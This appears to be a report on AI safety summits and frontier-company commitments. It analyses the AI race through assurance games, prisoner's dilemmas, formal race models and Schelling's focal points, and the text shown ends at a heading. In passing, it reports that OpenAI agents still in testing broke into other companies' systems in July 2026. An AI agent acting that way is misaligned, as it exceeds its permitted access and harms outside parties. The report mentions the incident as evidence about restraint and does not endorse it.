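# AI safety summits and frontier commitments as equilibrium selection

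## The summits, and what it means to select an equilibrium

The AI safety summits are international meetings where governments and AI companies discuss the risks of the most capable AI systems. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The meetings have produced several declarations, promises by AI companies, and a network of state-run institutes that study and test AI models. None of the declarations or promises has legal force.

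People often describe AI development as a race in which each developer would like more time for safety work but fears that a rival will use the delay to pull ahead. Whether a declaration without penalties can affect this race depends on the developers' incentives. If each developer gains by racing no matter what its rivals do, a declaration will not change its behavior. But if each would hold back if it were confident that the others would too, a meeting that supplied this confidence might change what companies do without changing any law. Game theorists would call this equilibrium selection. Nobody seems to have fully set out the idea that the summits worked this way, or could have, though parts of it appear in the literature on AI races and in policy researchers' accounts of the summits.

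### From Bletchley to New Delhi

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the Bletchley meeting to the alarm that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month they met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. Some Conservative politicians objected to inviting China, but the organisers thought an agreement would mean far less without Chinese support. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the result.

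Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration singles out "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and states that its developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

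South Korea and Britain held the next summit six months later and widened the agenda. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU backed the creation of more safety institutes. Sixteen companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below limits set in advance, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, records that the US Commerce and State Departments launched the network in San Francisco that November.

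The agenda of the AI Action Summit in Paris included the future of work, innovation and culture. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues had warned beforehand, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), that such a broad scope could shift attention from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies. The New Delhi summit a year later focused mainly on access and economic development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, including the United States and China, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counted more than 90, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley. On dangerous models, however, the declaration did little more than recognise the importance of security and of voluntary, industry-led measures (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact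 Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

| Meeting | Host | Stated theme | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration; Seoul commitments |
| San Francisco, November 2024 (launch of the institute network) | United States | A shared scientific basis for AI safety | Joint mission statement |
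| Paris, February 2025 | France | "Action", including work, innovation and culture | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are each about to choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means holding back the development or release of a model whose risks exceed a stated limit; publishing a safety document does not count. Racing means developing and releasing models as fast as possible, whatever the state of the safeguards. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

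| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If both companies restrain, one that switches to racing goes from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches to restraint goes from 2 to 0. Neither company gains by switching in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. The outcomes in which only one company restrains are not, since that company would do better to race (2 instead of 0) and its rival would do better to restrain (4 instead of 3). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

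Both companies like mutual restraint best, and that is still not enough to get them there. Say A believes that B will restrain with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p to A on average, because A gets 4 if B restrains and nothing if B races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). So restraint pays only if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, A will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint has 2.4. If A puts the chance at 80%, it will hold back, because restraint then has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing has 2.8. A's choice changes only because its forecast of B changes, since its technology and payoffs are the same in both cases.

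If the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a restrained rival, racing brings 5 and restraint 4; against a racing rival, racing brings 2 and restraint 0, as before. Mutual racing is now the only equilibrium, although both companies would still prefer 4 each to 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. By the same calculation as above, restraint is better only if 4p > 5p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2, which is impossible for a probability, so the companies race however much they trust each other.

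*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in order to criticise it, and warns readers to look only at the order of its made-up payoffs. The order is enough to count the equilibria, but the 2/3 figure also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) model a race between the United States and China as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their argument requires the 2 to go to the defector, though their printed table, read in the usual order, gives it to the other state.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it puts the chance that the other will do so above 1/9, and that threshold falls as the payoff from mutual restraint rises.

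In a game with two equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and habit or a text message might decide which one they choose. Equilibrium selection is the general term for whatever decides. Unlike the friends, the players in the AI case agree on which equilibrium is better, but a player who goes for it risks ending up alone with a payoff of 0.

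### Companies and governments

The parties whose restraint matters most directly are the companies that build frontier models. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI took part in a Bletchley session on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The Seoul list also included companies from Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The government had added further names by February 2025, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). States are indirect players, which can constrain the companies on their territory or decline to. The Seoul signatories recognised this role when they agreed to set their risk limits with input, "as appropriate", from the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters.

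A game between companies differs from a game between governments mainly because companies are subject to a higher authority. A government can change the game for companies within its reach by fining those that race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine worth 1.5 lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3.5 and leaves two racers with 0.5 each. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium again, and for restraint to be worthwhile, a company needs only a 1/2 probability that its rival will do the same. With a fine above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

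Nobody can do that to the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman count a public statement as a commitment device, because a state that breaks its word loses credibility. But they class it as a relatively weak one, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. Verification looks more promising to them. It lets each side see whether the other is cheating, without changing the payoffs.

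The stakes also differ, since a company that falls behind loses customers and investors, while a state that falls behind may fear military subordination. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that the stag hunt is easier for companies to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt. They expected cooperation to be harder where firms distrust one another and where winning is worth much more than losing. Both conditions probably apply to rival states.

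In practice the two games run at once and interfere with each other. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) found that players in their simulations fell into races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies alone arose especially when governments left developers broad autonomy and ignored the risks. A government may do so because it is competing too. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the most powerful models, then held off on introducing them. They suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere.

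At the Seoul summit, the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company commitments, but China did not sign the governments' declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* speculates that Beijing was using Zhipu's signature as a trial balloon. An American developer trying to predict what Chinese developers would do could have concluded either that they would keep the commitments or that they would not.

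### Four premises and what would count against them

To read the summits as equilibrium selection is to accept four premises:

1. More than one pattern of conduct is stable. General restraint would last if it took hold, and so would general racing.
2. Which pattern holds depends on what each party expects of the others.
3. The summits changed those expectations.
4. The change in expectations altered conduct.

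Writers on AI races have argued for versions of the claims about stability and expectations, mostly with states in mind. It is largely an inference that the summits changed anyone's expectations and, as a result, their conduct. Even if that inference is wrong, the summits could have been worthwhile because they led to the institutes and the scientific report on AI risk.

Racing and restraint would not both be stable if a leading developer would race even when certain that its rivals were holding back. Nor would they both be stable if developers held back whatever their rivals did, and in that case restraint would not require a summit. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations for two states: only racing is stable, only pausing is stable, both are, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. Interpreting the summits as equilibrium selection requires that both be stable, which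 may not be true for real developers. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, the unsafe choice has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does.

Companies race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also race in an assurance game when trust is low, so observing a race does not show which game they are playing. The heads of three leading developers urged Sunak to hold a summit, but this doesn't help much either. At most it suggests that they preferred mutual restraint to mutual racing, as players do in both games. A company's response to a rival that has visibly stopped would be better evidence, because the company would ease off in an assurance game but press its advantage in a prisoner's dilemma.

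Even if both patterns are stable, expectations might not decide between them. A company that delays a model because the model failed an internal test, or because a regulator ordered the delay, has reasons for restraint that don't depend on its rivals. If most of the restraint on record were of that kind, the second premise would be doubtful. It would be more doubtful still if a company became confident that its rivals had slowed down but kept to its old schedule anyway. The premise would gain support if a company openly tied its own limits to what others do.

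Nobody appears to have asked developers, before and after a summit, what they expected of one another, so the evidence that the summits changed expectations is indirect. Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with moving governments and companies to act and with giving safety teams more influence inside the companies. But they drew partly on a workshop with people who had organised the summits and so were not neutral, and a more influential safety team doesn't show that a company changed its beliefs about its competitors. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Seoul commitments were inspired by frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, which is a reason to doubt that the commitments changed expectations. Where a company promised only what it was already doing in public, its rivals learned little. The other 13 signatories are a better test, since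 some of them were promising something new.

The premise about conduct is the hardest to satisfy. It would fail if companies released the same models on the same dates, with the same safeguards, as they would have without any summit, or if they dropped their promises once these became burdensome. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In an early warning sign, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the report. Ritchie and colleagues quote a more positive account from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who says that his company hands over a model and the institute starts large-scale tests at once. But a company can give testers full access and still release on the day it had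 planned. The premise holds only if some model came out later than it otherwise would have, or not at all, because its developer expected the others to hold back too.

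## Whether mutual restraint can be stable

A summit can help developers settle on restraint only if that restraint would then last. It would not last in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each developer would race even if it were sure the others were holding back. Formal models of AI races differ on whether developers are in that position, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much a disaster would harm the developer making the choice, whether its rivals can respond if it abandons restraint, and how quickly they would notice.

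### How large the shared risk must be

The simplest condition for stable restraint comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Two countries want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe.

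A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff but loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Both countries then accelerate if c is 1. If c is 3, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline expects 6 from doing the same and only 5 from accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable.

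Mutual acceleration is also stable. Against a rival that accelerates, the baseline programme is worth 4 − c and acceleration is worth 6 − c, so acceleration is better by 2 however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a pessimistic theory on a similar cancellation of c. Tan argues that a player that waits loses the prize and suffers the catastrophe anyway, so fear of the catastrophe is no reason to wait. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI at an expected loss, and that smaller, earlier disasters would not slow them.

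But Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race has begun, whereas Tan's model starts once the race is under way. On this reading, the two results are compatible. Tan's result shows how hard it is to leave the racing equilibrium, but not whether another equilibrium exists.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of doom above which building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) alone is worse than joint restraint. If nobody builds one, nothing changes. A side that builds one alone either wins or dooms everyone by losing control of it. Building alone is therefore worse once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks doom is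 nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

According to the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, have both put the probability at 10% or more. That would make the race an assurance game for them if they also accept the nine-to-one ratio. A commenter objected that leaders might not accept that ratio, since a superintelligence could let them live more or less forever. Nobody has measured these valuations, and a government's may differ a good deal from a chief executive's.

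Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the opposite view, that racing is probably better whatever rivals do, because a developer that accelerates can capture the market if rivals hold back, and one that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. Universal acceleration would then be the only equilibrium, although everyone would prefer universal restraint. Developers in an assurance game also race when their rivals do, so the dispute is over whether racing is still better when rivals hold back. It is better only if the captured market outweighs the danger that the lone accelerator creates for itself, and Dasdan estimates neither. In a November 2026 revision, Dasdan corrects the paper's main theorem and describes the conditions it needs as plausible for AI, but does not claim to have established them.

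The earliest of these models has a single equilibrium for a different reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Disaster is worth 0 to every team, and success is worth 1 to the winner. For each set of conditions, there is one level of safety that no team wants to leave if the others keep to it.

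In one example, two teams do not know how capable either of them is, and the full range of skill affects the score as much as the full range of caution. If each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 1/2. If each considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, both choose full safety. A summit could do a lot of good by making such teams less hostile to one another, but it would be changing their payoffs, since they have only one equilibrium.

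These games are played once, whereas real developers repeatedly decide how fast to go. Repetition can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals can punish a developer that starts racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gave each company 4, racing alone gave 5 and mutual racing gave 2. A company that starts racing gains 1 for one round, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by racing for good. Dasdan gives the exact condition for this threat to be enough. If rivals always notice, a company holds back as long as it values the next round's payoff at least a third as much as the current one. If they notice only one time in ten, it has to value the next round's payoff at least 5/6 as much.

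Abraham and colleagues add the complication that the game ends as soon as somebody builds AGI. While AGI seems far off, the threat of later racing helps deter defection, because a defector could suffer from it for many rounds. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the threat weakens and the game reverts to its one-shot version. If that version is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when restraint matters most.

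### Racing and pacing at a chosen speed

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat the question in the most detail, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than a racing firm's capability. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, which is the disaster's chance of striking per unit of time, stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the firms care only about profit.

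Restraint in this model means pacing, or advancing together with the safety threshold at speed g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's. The threshold rises at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace. If both pace, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current annual profit. If both race, they are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + h) times that profit, where h is the yearly hazard, assumed constant above the threshold. Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms if h is above 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year.

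If h is below that, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can race and guarantee itself at least what it would earn if both raced.

A firm that slows down alone is worse off than one that slows down together with its rival, since it gives up 20 points of its own growth and gets no relief while the rival keeps racing. But if the firm is in the lead, slowing down removes the danger for a while, because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm's capability. It is therefore worthwhile for a leading firm to slow down if h is above 0.2, even if its rival never does.

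Fudenberg and Koh prove the general version, in which α is the growth that a racing firm gains and β is the growth that it takes from its rival:

| Hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the paper compares these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

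A summit can select between equilibria only in the range between the two cutoffs. In one of the paper's examples in this range, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit rate if it races, and 0.3396 if it first paces until its rival, which never slows down, has caught up. This small loss is enough to keep the firm racing, even though by the paper's formulas two level firms that paced together would earn 0.4 each. The range exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. Its width is (1 − g)β, which would be zero if the firms did not compete.

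Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so this case is also not a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 5% a year in the example, joint racing is worth about 6.7 years' profit and pacing is worth 5. The people who would like the firms to slow down are outsiders who bear the risk without sharing the profits. Trust between the firms would not help these outsiders. They would need rules or liability that made racing less profitable.

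A 10% yearly chance of losing everything is also a very high threshold. It depends on the invented growth figures and would be lower if profits grew more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted some of society's losses as their own. The LessWrong post reaches much lower thresholds partly because its players fear doom itself, while a profit-maximising firm can lose only its profits. Whether a developer is in an assurance game may therefore depend on whether its leaders consider only shareholders' returns or also their own risk of dying in the disaster.

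Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold in the example rises at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. A hazard of 6%, which previously supported only racing, then supports pacing as well. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that a pacing firm gives up, and in this model the second effect is stronger. However, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

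If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the hazard grows with distance, firms that care more about the future are more willing to pace, because the worst of the risk comes late in the race. When firms can respond to the whole history of the game and not just its current state, and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when both firms prefer it to joint racing. The threat of racing forever after any breach is then enough to sustain it.

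Assuming two equally able firms is a simplification that probably makes restraint look easier than it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical number of firms above which all of them race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The Seoul commitments started with 16 signatories, though few were close to the frontier. Being evenly matched can also be a problem in itself. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to win by cutting corners when they are level in the race.

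### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

In the game so far, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In reality, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which the rival can't see a new model and the model produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead equal to the length of the lag times the difference between their speeds. When the rival notices, it races too but can no longer close the gap, so a longer lag makes a breach more profitable.

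Between the two cutoffs, pacing is stable only if the lag is below a maximum length. With the invented figures used earlier, the formula gives a maximum of about six months for a hazard of 11% a year and about three years for a hazard of 15%. Above the upper cutoff pacing is stable at any lag, and below the lower one it is stable at none. If the lag is too long, both firms prefer joint pacing but cannot sustain it, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The same companies, with the same technology and fears, can therefore be in either game, depending on how quickly each can see what the other is doing.

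Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, which tests frontier models. But their version with a lag assumes that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it, which looks doubtful. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were still in testing, so some of the danger can arrive before rivals can see anything.

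More information about rivals can raise the risk of disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two very hostile teams face a 1/2 chance of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's capability, and a 2/3 chance if they know everyone's, because a team that finds a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. These teams choose only once, so they can learn how strong their rivals are but cannot react to what they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and visibility makes a breach less profitable. A body that tells developers how capable a rival's model is, but not whether the rival is keeping to its limits, could conceivably make matters worse.

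The stability of mutual restraint also depends on whether developers can stop for good. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that can never restart once they stop. Past a certain level of risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, as in an assurance game. But if the firms can observe each other perfectly, racing past that level is not an equilibrium, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see it, have nobody left to race against, and stop too. In the September model, firms can resume at any time, and racing remains an equilibrium between the cutoffs even with perfect visibility. The difference seems to be that a firm has much less reason to follow a rival's pause if the rival can resume at any time, which is true of every pause an AI company has announced so far.

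If news of a stop travels slowly, endless racing becomes an equilibrium in the July model too, and it is certain to end in disaster. In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. When it is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it gives each firm a reason to wait until the other has stopped.

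Restraint between governments could be stable at first but later become unstable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier development. The follower is six months behind the leader and gets most of its progress from copying it. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader could use that time to find out and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme would advance faster the later it began. A programme begun after two years would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

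The shorter this time gets, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, no pause would be possible. These figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the exact durations mean little. The mechanism does not depend on them, and it suggests that a pact would need steadily better inspection to remain stable. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in Gan's model.

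### Companies that held back alone

In each of the models described so far, a disaster harms everyone. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), it harms only the team that caused it. A team that skips safety work develops faster but may lose everything it has gained. Han and colleagues then let teams copy whichever strategy is doing best and study the outcome.

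If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, teams end up working safely when the chance of a private disaster is above 78%. When it is below 33%, they skip safety, and this is also better for them as a group. In between, they skip safety although they would all do better if nobody did. The authors argue that only this middle range needs outside intervention, and they suggest rewards and penalties.

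Part of that range is not a prisoner's dilemma, though. If the final prize is large, the payoffs in the paper imply that universal safety is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 67%. Universal carelessness is also stable, because a lone careful team never wins the prize. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria between 67% and 78%, and imitation leads the teams to the worse one. Teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do not improve the result, probably because a careless rival that gets ahead in the first round stays ahead.

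Private harm may explain some real conduct that the shared-risk models do not. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July 2026 wrote that no lab could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their predicament as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be an assurance game, because a developer that slows down alone loses out in both.

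Still, companies have held back on their own. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-ins had forced the company to pause its model training. When Anthropic disclosed in April that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, it had not released the model.

The claim that no lab can hold back alone is therefore false if taken literally, though it is more defensible as a claim about a company's overall pace. OpenAI's pause followed an accident that had harmed other firms, and continuing to train as before could have led to further break-ins, lawsuits and lost customers. Releasing a model that could exploit flaws in widely used software might have had similar consequences. Because the company itself bears these consequences, they can, like a large enough fine, make restraint its best choice whatever its rivals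 do. A company also gives up much less by withholding one model while developing others than by slowing down altogether.

Another possible explanation comes from Fudenberg and Koh's September model, in which a leading firm slows down in front of a racing rival if the hazard is high enough, because its restraint makes everyone, including itself, safer for a while. OpenAI may have believed it was in this position. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what determined the length of the pause. If OpenAI paused because continuing would have hurt its own interests, training should have resumed once the company had fixed the problem. If it was pacing itself as the leader, training should have resumed when a rival drew near. Neither explanation requires OpenAI to have expected anyone else to hold back. So these cases show that restraint is sometimes in a firm's interest, but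 they are poor evidence that mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

A better clue comes from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would call for a pause if all of his rivals were certain to join. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. The question is close to asking whether a developer would hold back if its rivals did, and in a prisoner's dilemma the honest answer would be no. But neither executive gave anything up by saying this on stage, and a developer could advocate a pause without pausing.

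Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If the companies were in a simple assurance game and could see one another clearly, they would not need enforcement, because nobody would gain by cheating. His worry makes equal sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or if each would keep to a pause if it could see the others doing the same, but cannot see them well enough.

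### How hard coordination would be

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that the obstacles are as great as people assume. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge danger and all keep building it. She thinks that if these four agreed to pause, they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to verify and police the pause. One of those people is the leader of China, and she sees no reason to assume that he cannot be persuaded or does not care about his own country's safety.

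The argument depends on the race being an assurance game, or close to one. Five people in a prisoner's dilemma would still race, however long they talked. If they are in an assurance game, their small number is an advantage, because each has only a few others to be sure of. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei are consistent with an assurance game.

Grace treats verification as a detail for capable people to sort out, but the formal models give most reason for doubt on this point. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the speed of detection determines whether a stable agreement is possible. The list of people may also be too short. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China, where developers of freely downloadable models are catching up. It also puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at about 40%, so the four executives would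 face many worried investors.

Still, Grace complains that the people in charge have hardly tried mutual restraint. If she is right, their continued racing is only weak evidence that they have to race.

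## Focal points and the Bletchley Declaration

In an assurance game, each developer holds back only if it expects the others to, and it cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether they will. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that such expectations can come from what he called a focal point, an option that stands out. People who need to match one another's choices look for such an option and choose it because they expect the others to notice it too. To select an equilibrium this way, a summit would have to make some form of restraint stand out to every developer.

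### How people meet without a plan

Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged nothing. More than half named Grand Central Station and almost all named noon, according to *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000). Any other place would have worked as well if both people had gone there. But the station stood out to people from New Haven because their trains arrive there, and each could guess that it stood out to the others. Schelling also asked people to name a positive number, trying to match a partner's. Random guesses would almost never match, but 40% said 1.

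A focal point depends on what people expect of one another, which makes it different from a majority opinion. McAdams describes an experiment in which 88 people named any flower they liked, and 35.2% said "rose". Another 90 people could earn more by naming the same flower as an unseen partner, and 66.7% of them said "rose". Two people picked at random from the first group would both have said "rose" about 12% of the time, and two from the second group about 44%. Many in the second group presumably thought of another flower first, then dropped it because they expected a partner to say "rose". The gap between opinion and expectation can also hinder coordination. Every AI developer could privately believe that the race is too fast while expecting none of the others to slow down.

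Focal points guide behavior differently from norms and contracts. People follow a norm partly because they think they ought to, or because others would disapprove if they didn't. The parties to a contract have agreed to its terms, and a court can make them pay for breaking it. Someone who waits at the Empire State Building while the other person waits at Grand Central misses the meeting, but hasn't broken a norm or a contract. A focal point works only because people already want to match each other's choices, so it can't help developers in a prisoner's dilemma.

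### Common knowledge and public ceremonies

A message may fail to create a focal point even if everyone has heard it. In the assurance game from the start of the report, companies A and B each hold back only if they think the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose a regulator writes to both, proposing that they stop at a certain limit, and each letter has an even chance of getting lost. A company that receives no letter races. If A receives its letter, it thinks B is at most 1/2 likely to hold back, so it races too. The same is true of B, so both companies race even if both letters arrive.

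Now suppose A finds out that B's letter arrived, but B doesn't know whether A's arrived. B still thinks there is at most a 1/2 chance that A will hold back, so B races. A can work this out, so it races too, even though both companies have read the proposal and A knows that they have.

If the regulator reads the proposal aloud with both companies in the room, these doubts disappear. Each company hears it, sees the other hear it, and knows that the other has seen this. The philosopher David Lewis called this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nobody can think through infinitely many steps, but McAdams suggests that it should be enough for people to have good reason to believe the later ones, even if they never think about them.

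Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies by their ability to create common knowledge. People at a ceremony receive a message and also see who else has received it. Discussing the book, *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) describes a ritual that the whole population attends as the simplest way to create such knowledge. For populations too scattered to gather, Chwe's examples include advertising and the morning newspaper.

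On this account, a ceremony can change what people do even if everyone there already knows its content. The account applies naturally to Bletchley, because the heads of three leading developers had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI five months earlier. Britain published the declaration on the first day and ten companies met with governments on the second, so no developer in the room could doubt that its rivals knew what the governments had agreed. The effect on restraint depends on what developers were supposed to do under the agreement.

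### Guidance without a penalty

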